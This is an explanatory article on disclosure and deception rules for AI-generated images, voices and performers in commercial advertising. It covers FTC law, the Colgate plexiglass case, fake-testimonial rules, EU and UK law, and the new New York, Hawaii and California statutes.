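# Disclosure rules for synthetic media in commercial advertising

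## Synthetic media in advertising and why disclosure is asked for

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that a computer has generated or substantially altered. Most are now made with generative AI, software that produces a new picture, clip or voice from a written instruction or a sample. Advertisers use them to show models who do not exist, celebrities who did not take part in the shoot and places nobody photographed. A disclosure rule requires somebody in the advertising business to tell the audience that an advertisement contains synthetic media. Usually that means a visible label, a notice that a viewer or listener can perceive without any tool. Some rules also require machine-readable marking, which is a watermark or signed metadata in the file that the audience does not see. Most rules that deal with synthetic media by name are recent. New York's law on computer-made performers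 in advertisements took effect on 9 June 2026, and the labelling article of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Much older rules against misleading advertising also apply.

Generative AI is already common in video advertising. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the American trade body for digital advertising, surveys video ad buyers every year. Its July 2026 release, *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning*, projected that a third of those buyers' ads would use generative AI in 2026, up from a quarter in 2025, and that 43% would in 2027. This use can range from inventing an actor to tidying a background.

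A count of finished advertisements gives a lower number. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, collected 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads in September 2026 and ran them through its own detector. As Rijo (2026) reported in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, the detector flagged 8.9% of them as AI-generated or manipulated, and only two of the flagged files came with ad text that mentioned AI. Resemble profits from alarming results, and its sample included resellers and scam pages as well as brands' own accounts. On the other hand, it did not check the sound in most of the files, so it would have missed a synthetic voice over real footage. The count of two covers only the ad text and would probably miss a notice in the picture.

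### What computers now make for advertisements

The clearest case of synthetic media in advertising is an invented person. In August 2025 the print edition of Vogue carried a two-page advertisement for the clothing brand Guess, in which a blonde woman modelled two dresses. The London agency Seraphinne Vallora had generated her with AI. According to Allison's *Her features are flawless*, the agency's founders say such a job can take several weeks and hundreds of attempts, as they work on the texture, movement and details of the product. Vogue disclosed in a tiny notice in the top corner of one page that the images were AI-generated. American state laws call such a figure a synthetic performer if it isn't recognisable as a particular real person.

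A synthetic figure that people would recognise as a particular real person is a digital replica. Protzmann (2026), an attorney at the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, makes the same distinction in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*. In 2026 Coca-Cola built a campaign around an AI version of the football manager José Mourinho, who had already lent his likeness to Snickers for a similar purpose in 2024. A celebrity's appearance usually works as an endorsement, which consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. Even when the celebrity has consented, it is not obvious whose opinion a clone expresses. Steve Slivka of the firm Manifest, quoted in Digiday's *Coca-Cola's AI-powered José Mourinho campaign could signal a shift in celebrity partnerships*, called a virtual character "virtually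 liking a brand" a ruse.

Advertisers can also show synthetic images instead of the real product. In January 2026 the seller WiggyDog ran a paid ad on Meta for a toy robot dog. It showed a puppy climbing out of a toy box, wagging its tail and licking someone's hand, while the voice-over said the toy had completely fooled a neighbour who was a vet. Twenty-two people complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the United Kingdom. WiggyDog sent no evidence that the toy looked or behaved like a dog, and the ASA ruled the ad misleading. ITV News looked into this toy and similar products, and the STV News article *'Robot puppy' Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* reported that buyers had received items very different from what they ordered.

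Advertisers also use synthetic media to invent scenes. In July 2025, the clothing chain H&M released a campaign in which "digital twins" of models posed against cityscapes. FashionUnited's article *H&M turns to AI 'digital twins' in new campaign* described both the figures and the backdrops as AI-generated, so the campaign combined replicas of models with invented settings.

Synthetic voices are harder to notice. For the 2026 World Cup, the actor Matthew McConaughey made a television commercial for his tequila brand, and the voice company ElevenLabs used AI to put his speech into six other languages. According to EMARKETER's *ElevenLabs helps Pantalones take McConaughey's voice global for FIFA*, viewers hear his own Texan cadence in Portuguese or Japanese. This is among the most benign uses of a synthetic voice, because he spoke the original lines and has a stake in both companies.

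The last kind of content is copy, the written text of an advertisement. In July 2025 the website of an Australian operator, Tasmania Tours, recommended the "peaceful escape" of Weldborough Hot Springs. Weldborough has a cold river but no hot springs. The owner of its pub said that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour to bathe in the springs. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that an outside marketing firm had used AI to produce the site's content. Text is a marginal case of synthetic media because readers do not mistake a sentence for a recording. The EU's definition of a deepfake, for example, covers images, audio and video but not text.

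### A false claim and a hidden origin

People may object to advertisements like these either because they misrepresent the product or because they hide the fact that a computer made what the audience sees or hears.

Whether an ad misleads buyers about the product is a separate question from whether it passes off synthetic media as real, as the robot dog ad shows. The ASA described the animals on screen as "real and/or AI-generated puppies" and did not determine which they were, because its decision did not depend on the answer. If WiggyDog had filmed live puppies, there would have been no synthetic media to label, but the ad would have misled buyers just as badly. If the company had instead filmed the actual toy doing only what it can do, and generated the girl who opens the box, buyers would have learned nothing false about the toy but would have taken a computer-generated child for a real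 one.

An AI label discloses only how an advertisement was made. Had WiggyDog put "made with AI" under its puppies, customers would still not have known what would arrive in the post. The British advertising industry's own voluntary guidance, the Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026), says advertisers should never use clearly misleading content, "whether GenAI-use is disclosed or not".

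Sometimes, though, hiding that an ad is synthetic makes its claim false. If a generated woman tells viewers that a cream cleared her skin, her testimonial is untrue whether or not the cream works, because she doesn't exist. Lawyers would call her non-existence material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision about the product. The Advertising Association lists invented testimonials and reviews among the cases where advertisers should consider disclosure, along with synthetic voices of real people and AI spokespersons whom viewers could take for human. It adds that where the use of AI might sway a purchase, the ad is probably unlawful anyway.

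The Guess advertisement falls somewhere between the toy and the testimonial. The dresses are real but the model is not, so the agency rendered the way the cloth hangs. If the rendering is accurate, the only question is the image's origin, but if it makes the cut look better than it is, shoppers also have a complaint about the dress.

Regulators have acted on different concerns. The ASA acted because the ad gave a false impression of the toy. New York requires a notice if an ad includes a synthetic performer, even if the ad is not otherwise misleading, according to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026).

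### Who asks for disclosure, and why

Governments mostly cite deception as the reason for requiring disclosure. In December 2025, South Korea announced that it would require advertisers to label AI-generated ads, after a wave of promotions in which fabricated experts or deepfaked celebrities recommended weight-loss pills, cosmetics and illegal gambling sites. Officials were most worried about older people, who struggle to tell whether content is AI-made. Kim (2025), in *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*, reports that the food and drug ministry counted about 59,000 illegal online ads for food and medicines in 2023, more than 96,700 in 2024 and 68,950 in the first nine months of 2025. Those totals include ads made without AI, so they show that false advertising is widespread but not how much of it AI caused. Labels are also limited as a remedy, because a seller who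 invents a doctor is unlikely to disclose it.

Performers have a different worry, that AI will replace them. Rashmita Bardalai, a fashion lecturer whom Allison interviewed about the Guess pictures, thought the brand may have wanted to save the cost of a traditional shoot, which includes the model's fee. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, was the biggest supporter of New York's law, according to the Associated Press, in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill at the union's New York office. LaborPress' *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA NY Office* gives the stated aims as to "mitigate performance replacement", prevent deception and affirm the value of human performance.

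Disclosure rules can protect actors' jobs only indirectly, because an advertiser who labels a synthetic performer may still use one in every campaign. The label helps actors only if it puts audiences off, or if brands expect it to and hire a person instead. Experiments can test whether labels have this effect, and the union's case depends on the answer more than its public statements suggest.

The broadest reason for disclosure is to protect trust in images generally. In their justification for the bill, New York's legislators wrote that, without notice, synthetic performers and manipulated media weaken a person's ability to "distill fact from fiction" (quoted by the law firm MSK in *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI*, 2025). In the same sentence they referred to a "false news narrative", a phrase that hardly fits a dress advertisement. The argument makes more sense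 if the effect is cumulative. A single picture does little harm, but people who see thousands of unmarked ones may stop believing photographs at all. That would harm everybody, and a buyer misled by one ad could hardly sue over it. Advertisers have a narrower version of the same concern, and the Advertising Association wrote its guide largely to maintain public confidence in advertising.

Labels would not resolve some objections to synthetic advertising. Melissa Wilton of the Butterfly Foundation, an Australian eating disorder charity, told Allison that AI models may lead people to pursue unattainable looks. She cited a 2024 survey for Dove in which almost half of Australian women felt pressure to change their appearance because of online content, even when they knew the images were fake.

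The advertising trade mostly opposed a legal duty to disclose in New York. In *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition*, the 4As, the American association of advertising agencies, argued that AI tools are not inherently misleading, that human creatives direct them, and that truth-in-advertising rules already apply to the resulting ads. This is a fairly strong answer to the worry about deception, because existing law already covers false claims. It does not address actors' work or confidence in photographs, so a legislator who cares about those can accept the whole argument and still vote for the bill.

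### Four families of rule

An advertiser with a finished film may have to check four sets of rules. The most general is consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to mislead buyers by any means. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban on deceptive practices, and in the United Kingdom the main statute is now the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The advertising industry also writes its own codes and pays someone to apply them. The ASA applies one such code. Under its recent guidance on AI, as the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised it, the existing rules apply in full however the advertiser made the ad.

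Users accept a platform's policies when they open an account. Instagram and TikTok require users to disclose realistic AI-made content, which then carries a label, as the BBC noted in *H&M to use digital clones of models in ads and social media*. AI labelling laws, including those of New York, the EU and South Korea, are the newest type of rule. Consumer law and the industry codes depend on whether an advertisement misleads, while platform policies and labelling laws depend mainly on how it was made and how real it looks. An advertisement can therefore satisfy a labelling law and still be unlawful for misleading people, or be honest about the product and still need a label.

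Disclosure rules must also assign the duty to someone, and several parties handle an advertisement. The advertiser sells the product and pays for the advertisement. An agency often makes the film or picture. A publisher, such as a magazine or broadcaster, carries it, or a platform such as Facebook sells the space and shows it to users. For the Guess pictures, Guess was the advertiser, Seraphinne Vallora the agency and Vogue the publisher. When the Australian broadcaster ABC sent questions to Vogue, the magazine forwarded them to Guess, which had not replied by the deadline.

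Lawmakers differ on who should be responsible for disclosure. New York's bill made the advertiser or the business that commissions the ad liable, but not the outlet or platform that distributes it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025). The EU requires the deployer, its term for whoever uses an AI system professionally, to disclose a deepfake. The deployer may be the brand or its agency. South Korean officials wanted whoever creates, edits and posts the content to label it, and platform operators to make sure that advertisers comply.

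Handing the work to someone else is a poor defence. Scott Hennessy, who owns Tasmania Tours, said his company normally reviewed its contractor's posts and that some had gone out by mistake while he was abroad, but the hot springs were still advertised under his company's name. Golden Vape, an e-cigarette seller, had a stronger excuse. A third-party site, Shoparade, had automatically turned its eBay listing into a Google ad that breached the British code's rules on e-cigarettes. Golden Vape said it had never run or approved any advertising on Google, but the ASA still held it responsible, as RPC reported in *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen*.

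## Does the advertisement mislead, with or without a label?

An advertiser should check whether a film misleads buyers before asking whether it needs an AI label, because a label often can't fix a misleading film. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", wording that Congress added in 1938.

### The deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, set out its test for deception in a letter to a congressional committee (FTC, 1983). An advertisement is deceptive if it contains a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The agency does not have to show that the advertisement actually misled anyone.

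The FTC judges the impression that the whole advertisement makes, including its pictures and sound, so a generated image of clear skin beside a jar of cream is a claim about the cream even without words. An omission is harder to challenge because it is deceptive only if it makes something else in the advertisement misleading. Under the 1983 statement, an advertiser may lawfully leave out facts that consumers would find useful. Failing to mention AI is therefore not deceptive in itself, and a challenger has to identify the false belief that the omission produces.

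The reasonable consumer is a member of the advertisement's target audience, such as children, older people or the terminally ill. An advertiser isn't liable for every odd misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, which is the FTC's example from a 1963 case. But if reasonable people could read an advertisement in several ways and one of those readings is false, the advertiser is liable for it. FTC staff guidance sets the threshold for such a reading at "a significant minority" of consumers. This matters for synthetic media because some people spot it more easily than others. A seller who targets retirees with a video of a generated doctor can't defend it by showing that students wouldn't have been fooled.

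The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with implied claims that the seller meant to make and anything significant about health or safety. It usually presumes the same of a product's cost and how well it works. For other information, it may need evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey. In most advertisements, whether the model is a real person falls outside these categories. If an advertiser tests an AI label and finds that it cuts sales, the result is some evidence that the model not being real was material.

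### Colgate's sandpaper

The most useful precedent for synthetic media is *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case about television commercials that used plexiglass in place of sandpaper. Judge Aldrich (1963) recounted that Colgate-Palmolive ran the commercials in 1959 for a shaving cream, Rapid Shave, at the suggestion of its agency, Ted Bates. An announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturising power on tough, dry sandpaper: "apply . . . soak . . . and off in a stroke". On screen, somebody spread the cream on a rough surface and a razor immediately shaved it clean.

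Real sandpaper of that kind needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The surface on screen was plexiglass with sand stuck to it, because real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on the television of the day. The FTC's hearing examiner dismissed the complaint because he thought neither point was material. In December 1961 the Commission reversed him and treated the hidden plexiglass as a deception in its own right, separate from the false soaking time.

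The Commission's first order was so broad that it seemed to ban every undisclosed prop in television advertising. Its lawyer argued that a celebrity who said "I love Lipsom's iced tea" while drinking something else would be deceiving the public. The appeals court threw the order out. In May 1963 the Commission issued a narrower one, which covered only tests, experiments and demonstrations that an advertiser presents as actual proof of a claim. The appeals court refused to enforce that part as well, reasoning that an accurate picture of what a product can do deceives nobody.

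The companies made the same argument to the Supreme Court, that buyers care whether the cream will perform as it did on television, not how the crew filmed it. Chief Justice Warren (1965) rejected this in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*. He found three messages in the commercials: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that the viewer was watching that experiment. He assumed for the appeal that the first two were true, but the third was still false because the viewer was not watching the experiment.

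Warren also explained why the falsehood was material. A seller may not invent a higher former price, even if the goods are worth what the buyer pays, or pass off reprocessed goods as new, even if they are just as good. In such cases the seller lies to get around a preference that he finds annoying or irrational, and Warren considered the wish to see proof a preference of the same kind. He thought the closest comparison was with a false testimonial, because in both cases the seller tells the public that it can rely on something other than his word. The companies complained that telling viewers about the plexiglass would be impractical. Warren replied that if television could not show a simulated demonstration truthfully, it was the wrong medium for that commercial.

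The appeals court had said that it could not distinguish the Rapid Shave commercial from one that praises ice cream while showing a scoop of mashed potato. Warren saw a clear difference. An advertiser may show actors happily eating mashed potato that looks like ice cream, because the potato is not being used as proof. But if the commercial invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves, and perhaps to compare it with a rival's product, the potato becomes evidence and the advertiser may not hide it.

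An advertiser cannot escape liability by blaming a contractor. In *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), the crew for a car-glass commercial had filmed through an open window. The glass company said that the film producer was an independent contractor and that it had known nothing about the window, but the court held it liable anyway. A brand might make the same argument today if its agency delivered a finished clip without saying which parts were generated.

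### From plexiglass to generated video

Suppose the maker of a stain remover generates a clip in which red wine vanishes from a white shirt while a voice says "watch this". Colgate's shaving commercial used a real razor and real cream, but in this clip no stain was removed, and the software produced the result the maker asked for. If the product can't remove the stain that fast, the clip makes a false claim about it, and labeling the scene as AI-generated doesn't correct that claim.

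Even if the product does work that fast, the clip is deceptive under *Colgate* unless the maker discloses that the scene is computer-made. A label makes a legal difference here because the Commission's order covered only undisclosed props. It also removes most of the reason for showing the clip, since viewers who know that a computer drew the shirt must take the maker's word for how fast the product works. Few advertisers today could claim that a camera can't show the real thing, so filming an actual shirt is usually better.

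An AI-generated model who merely holds a bottle of stain remover is like the actors with the mashed potato. Nobody takes her existence as proof that the product works, so *Colgate* gives no reason to disclose that she is AI-generated. That changes when her body displays the result, for example if she is wearing the foundation or has just washed her hair with the shampoo. Clothes are a harder case, because a shopper who studies the Guess pictures to see how a dress hangs is using computer-rendered cloth as evidence, and fashion advertisements generally invite that. On this reasoning, such advertisements are closer to Warren's line than the phrase "only a model" suggests.

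Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted by Net Influencer, said it was not obvious that people could be "deceived in a way that matters" just because a lifelike person in an advertisement is not real. The libertarian Reason Foundation made a similar argument to California's senators in May 2026. It pointed out that California does not make advertisers disclose that the people in their commercials are actors, and that notices such as "actor portrayal" exist to stop viewers from mistaking a performer for a genuine customer. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach to artificial intelligence advertising* (2026) therefore proposed requiring advertisers to disclose a synthetic performer only when it appears as a customer or gives a professional endorsement.

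This is mostly right as an account of deception law. Audiences know that advertisers pay people to smile at products, and learning that a computer generated the smile changes little of what they believe about the product. But the advertiser can't simply dismiss a preference for real models as silly, because Warren quoted an older judgment that the public is entitled to what it chooses, even if it chooses on a whim. A better defense is that the advertiser never claimed the model was real. That defense was weak when almost every photograph of a woman showed a real woman, but it gets stronger as generated pictures become common and people stop assuming the model is real.

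Freund's doubt is less convincing for a virtual influencer, a computer-made character with its own social media account. Samantha Rothaus, another lawyer quoted by Net Influencer, said that people "really can get misled" when the whole account is fictional and they don't know it. Followers may think the character is a real person who goes on holiday, has skin trouble and buys things. If so, they are likely to take each recommendation as based on that person's experience.

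### Invented customers

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies Section 5 of the FTC Act to endorsements. The Guides lack the force of law, but the agency can bring a Section 5 case over a practice that departs from them. Under the Guides, an endorser may "be or appear to be" an individual, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reads this definition as covering virtual influencers and people who do not exist.

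Some figures who speak in an advertisement are not endorsers, such as two shoppers discussing detergent in an obviously fictional scene or an announcer who plainly speaks for the company. But if an advertisement represents that an endorser uses the product, the endorser must actually have used it, which a generated figure cannot do. If it presents people as actual customers, the advertiser must use actual customers in both picture and sound, or clearly disclose that the people are not customers. An endorser presented as an expert must actually have the qualifications, and a generated doctor has none.

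An advertiser may want to keep a real customer's words and generate only the face. The Guides do not rule this out, as long as the new face does not misrepresent a material attribute of the person who gave the testimonial. The FTC illustrates this rule, in the section *General considerations*, with a customer who truthfully says she lost 50 pounds on diet shakes, going from 300 to 250. The website shows her words beside a picture of someone who appears to weigh about 100 pounds, which suggests that the shakes took away a third of her body weight, from 150 pounds to 100. The FTC wrote the example about photographs of other people, but an advertiser could easily make the same mistake with an image generator, since these tend to produce slim people with good skin.

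The second document is a binding rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR part 465, in force since 21 October 2024. A business may not write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the speaker exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. Agencies are liable as well as brands. A brand that runs a false testimonial about its own product is liable if it knew or should have known it was false. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which staff drafted for companies suspected of breaking the rule.

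The FTC first proposed to ban any testimonial by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would cover harmless speech such as satire. The FTC (2024) concluded that the ban could also cover virtual influencers, which it did not intend, so it limited the rule to material misrepresentations. FTC staff say the rule does not impose a blanket ban on the stock avatars that TikTok offers advertisers. However, an avatar's testimonial breaks the rule if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. So does a celebrity's avatar that praises a product without the celebrity's permission, if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had endorsed it.

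An advertisement might show a generated woman who says that a cream cleared her eczema in a week, with "AI-generated" in the corner of the screen. Croke Fairchild advise clients that the label does not make this lawful, because "the endorsement itself is the violation". The rule's text supports them, though less directly than that phrase implies. A viewer who sees the label could still think that the AI presenter is speaking a real customer's words, which the rule would allow. To correct that belief, the advertiser would have to add that no customer ever said them, which would contradict the advertisement.

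Answering a question about review websites, FTC staff wrote that a disclosure can't cure an express false claim, though it may cure an implied one if it changes the overall impression. "It cleared my eczema" is an express claim. The agency has also tested weaker disclaimers by showing people testimonials that prominently carried either "Results not typical" or a longer warning that the reader was unlikely to have similar results. Neither did enough to stop people from thinking that the results were generally representative. Even if an advertiser made the scene so obviously fictional that viewers didn't take it as a testimonial, it would still need evidence that the cream treats eczema.

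The FTC's main AI proposal of 2026 does not address advertisements with synthetic people, so the 2023 Guides and the 2024 rule remain the texts to check for those. The proposal, a draft policy statement published on 1 July, concerns AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). In it, the FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that force such steering. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the draft with the agency's earlier AI work, most of which dealt with false claims about what AI products can do.

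### The same question in Europe and Britain

The European Union's counterpart to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into their national laws. Its test is whether a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. Under Article 6, an advertisement can be a misleading action when its overall presentation deceives, even if every statement in it is correct. The subjects listed in the article include the results to be expected from a product and the "material features of tests or checks" carried out on it, so it would cover Colgate's sandpaper demonstration.

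Under Article 7, a trader misleads by omission when it leaves out or hides information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The article also treats any information that other EU law requires in advertising as material. The directive's list of such requirements is older than the AI Act but expressly non-exhaustive, so a missing deepfake label might one day count as a misleading omission as well as a breach of the AI Act. The rule on invented customers is simpler, because a 2019 amendment added false consumer reviews and endorsements to the directive's blacklist, which bans them without any need to show that they influenced a purchase.

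Since April 2025, the United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has also prohibited misleading actions and omissions that are likely to change the average consumer's decision. It bans fake consumer reviews in all circumstances. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, whereas previously it had to go to court.

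### Withdraw, correct or disclose

The order of the checks matters, because a label is the cheapest remedy and so the one that a busy advertiser will try first.

1. Write down what a viewer would believe about the product after watching once, pictures included, and compare it with the evidence. Correct whatever is false or unproven. If nothing is left after the correction, withdraw the advertisement. WiggyDog's film would have gone this way, because the puppy was the whole pitch.
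2. Pick out anyone who seems to speak from experience or expertise. If no real person stands behind the words, withdraw the testimonial or find a real customer. If the words are genuine and only the face is generated, disclose that, and check that the face doesn't exaggerate the result.
3. Look for any moment that asks viewers to trust their own eyes. Film the product doing it, or, if the product really can do it, disclose in that scene that the picture is computer-made.
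4. If the advertisement passes all of these checks, the law on misleading advertising will rarely call for a label. A labelling statute still may, even for the silent model with the bottle.

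## American state laws on synthetic performers

Section 396-b of New York's General Business Law requires a notice whenever a synthetic performer appears in an advertisement, even if the performer is silent. No one has to show that the ad misled a buyer. Hawaii and California passed their own laws on computer-generated people later in 2026. Hawaii's law does not require a label. California's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers some advertisements that New York's leaves out, such as radio spots.

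### New York, element by element

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) added definitions, the new disclosure duty (in subdivision 3) and several exclusions to section 396-b. Since 1965, that section has made it a misdemeanor for dealers to advertise goods without making clear that they are dealers.

The act defines a synthetic performer as a "digitally created asset" that a computer has created, reproduced or modified using generative AI or "a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to give the impression of an audiovisual or visual performance by a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

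This definition depends on the maker's intent, so a slightly waxy model still counts if the maker meant her to pass for a person. Croke Fairchild note that the statute never uses the word "realism", the usual shorthand among marketers. Because the definition includes performers made with "a software algorithm", the duty to disclose may also cover conventional computer animation made without AI. A still picture can be a visual performance, and Croke Fairchild list AI-generated models in product photography among the likely candidates for disclosure. A generated landscape or an AI-written headline needs no notice, because it contains no performer.

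The law requires anyone who deals in goods or services and makes an advertisement for them to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer in the ad. The legislature did not define "conspicuously", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) suggests that courts may have to borrow from other standards, such as those for paid influencer posts.

The duty applies only where that person "has actual knowledge". A brand that licenses a stock photo of a family without knowing that software generated it owes no notice until it finds out. The law is less clear when the agency knows and the brand's marketing manager does not. The first print of the bill counted the knowledge of an "agent or employee", but the legislature deleted those words. A court will still have to attribute somebody's knowledge to the company, since a company can know things only through its staff. However,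 the deletion gives a brand a fair argument that its outside agency's knowledge doesn't count.

Under this condition, a brand that carefully records which tools and prompts its agency used is collecting the knowledge that triggers the duty to disclose. Croke Fairchild recommends keeping the records anyway, because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court and the brand needs the same records to prove that an exclusion applies.

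The legislature excluded four kinds of case:

- Audio advertisements need no notice, so a synthetic voice may read a radio or podcast spot. A synthetic voice over a film is less certain, and Croke Fairchild advise clients not to assume that it is exempt.
- The law does not apply where the use of AI "solely involves the language translation of a human ...".
- Advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer consistently with the work. A trailer can show the film's own synthetic character without a notice.
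- Newspapers, television networks, streaming services, billboards and other media are not liable for carrying an ad that lacks its notice. On Croke Fairchild's reading, this protects them only as carriers, so a platform that makes advertisements itself could still owe the duty for those.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The act does not define a violation, so a retailer that runs 200 unlabelled pictures of generated models could owe $1,000 if the campaign counts as one violation or $996,000 if each picture counts separately. The legislature did not name an enforcer or give the public an express right to sue. Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce the act under general powers.

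It is also unclear how far New York's law reaches outside the state. The old dealer rule in subdivision 2 covers advertisements placed before the public "in this state", but subdivision 3 lacks that phrase. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the duty applies to any ad distributed to New York audiences, wherever the advertiser is based. Croke Fairchild considers the question open but would treat national campaigns as covered, which is sensible because compliance requires only a line of text.

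### Summaries of the wrong draft

Croke Fairchild found that several published summaries of the New York law still describe a superseded version. The enacted bill is S.8420-A. The original S.8420 made the exclusion for media depend on a five-day period to correct the ad after written notice, and it counted the knowledge of agents and employees. A summary that includes these provisions is based on the original bill. The sponsor's memorandum described a definition that included audio performances, but the enacted definition omits the word "audio". Some descriptions were written for lobbying, such as the 4As' description of the 2025 bill as covering likenesses of "real or fictional individuals". The enacted definition leaves out recognisable real people.

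Kelley Drye's *Hawaii Enacts a "Synthetic Performer" Law* incorrectly states that Hawaii enacted a law "virtually identical" to New York's. A Hawaii bill included a similar disclosure requirement, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

### Hawaii's law is about consent

The Hawaii Legislature's Act 247, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), took effect when Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July 2026. It prohibits knowingly publishing a realistic digital imitation of an identifiable person in connection with an advertisement without that person's express written permission. An imitation is realistic if a reasonable person would believe it authentic. The act covers digital replicas and has no rule on invented people. The Governor of Hawaii's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) likewise presents it as a law on deepfakes.

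An advertiser who clones an actor's face without permission breaks the law even if the ad is prominently labelled "AI-generated". The actor can sue to stop the ad and to recover either actual damages or up to $25,000 per advertisement, plus punitive damages if there was malice. The actor's estate can sue for up to ten years after death. Parody, news reporting and biographical works are exempt, and so are media that merely carry the ad. The act defines an imitation as appearing in "a sound recording or audiovisual work", so a faked photograph on a poster may fall outside it.

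An earlier Hawaii Senate draft had a second part on synthetic performers, with New York's penalties. It would have required a notice only if the advertiser used the performer in a "materially deceptive manner", either by passing it off as a real person with personal experience of the product or by falsely giving it a professional qualification, such as a doctor's licence. The Reason Foundation had asked California for much the same limit. The silent model would have needed no label under this draft. The Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (2026) records that House and Senate negotiators removed the whole part, without giving a reason.

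Kelley Drye also told readers that complying with New York's law likely meant complying with Hawaii's. That is wrong for an ad that uses a cloned actor. New York's section 396-b requires no notice because the actor is recognisable, but Hawaii prohibits the ad unless the actor agreed. New York has separate laws on the use of a person's likeness, which section 396-b does not change.

### California's version

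Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. The union SAG-AFTRA sponsored it. *SB 1050* (2026), from the legislative tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the signed text, which has no start date or urgency clause. Most Californian bills of that kind take effect on the following 1 January, so advertisers have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

California's definition of a synthetic performer includes a "digital figure, voice, or representation" made wholly or partly with generative AI. It must create the realistic impression of a performance by a human who is not recognisable as any identifiable person. The definition excludes conventional animation, which involves no generative AI, and what Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, call "a stylized android". Because the definition covers voices and the law does not exclude audio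 advertisements, an invented radio announcer needs a disclosure in California but not in New York.

The law applies only if the synthetic performer appears "prominently", which the legislature defined in three ways. The performer may demonstrate or illustrate the product in the foreground, provide or voice the narration or commercial message, or illustrate or react to that narration or message. The silent model with the bottle qualifies in the first way.

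California has no actual-knowledge condition, so a brand can't defend itself by saying that its agency never told it. SB 1050 makes a missing label a violation of section 17500, the state's false advertising statute, which prohibits statements that the advertiser knew or should have known were misleading. A brand might therefore try the weaker defence that the same standard applies to missing labels. But SB 1050 does not repeat that standard, and a brand that failed to ask its agency would be liable even under it.

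It is unclear whether SB 1050 covers still images. The act's definition of an advertisement begins with an "audio, video, or audiovisual message" and then lists statements, audiovisual recordings, digital communications and any other representation meant to induce a purchase. A photograph on Instagram is a digital communication, so it is an advertisement unless "audio, video, or audiovisual" describes the whole list rather than only "message".

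The second reading has more support. The bill originally covered "any message" and the other listed items, with no adjective before them. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) set out an amendment that inserted "audiovisual" after "any", as part of a package addressing concerns about the bill's scope. The insertion would have achieved very little if a photograph could still qualify as some "other representation". The act also defines an advertising medium as one that carries "an audio or audiovisual advertisement". The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), describes the duty as applying to "any video or audio advertisement", although a press release does not bind a court.

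There are also arguments that the law covers still images. If "audiovisual" already described every item in the list, the drafters had no need to write "audiovisual recording". They also mentioned a "visual" performance separately from an audiovisual one, though that word could refer to a silent video. A printed page like the Guess advertisement is probably outside the law. For stills online, labeling is safer, and New York's law will usually require it anyway.

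Publishers and platforms have no duty to check advertisements. In California, if a court finds that an ad breaks the law or orders its creator to stop publishing it, a platform served with the order must remove the ad and stop accepting payment for it. New York has no such requirement.

California enforces the labelling requirement through two older laws. A missing label counts as false advertising, a misdemeanor, and is also grounds for a civil suit under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the court weighs factors such as wilfulness and the defendant's assets. Private plaintiffs who have lost money can get it back and obtain an order to stop the practice, but cannot win damages.

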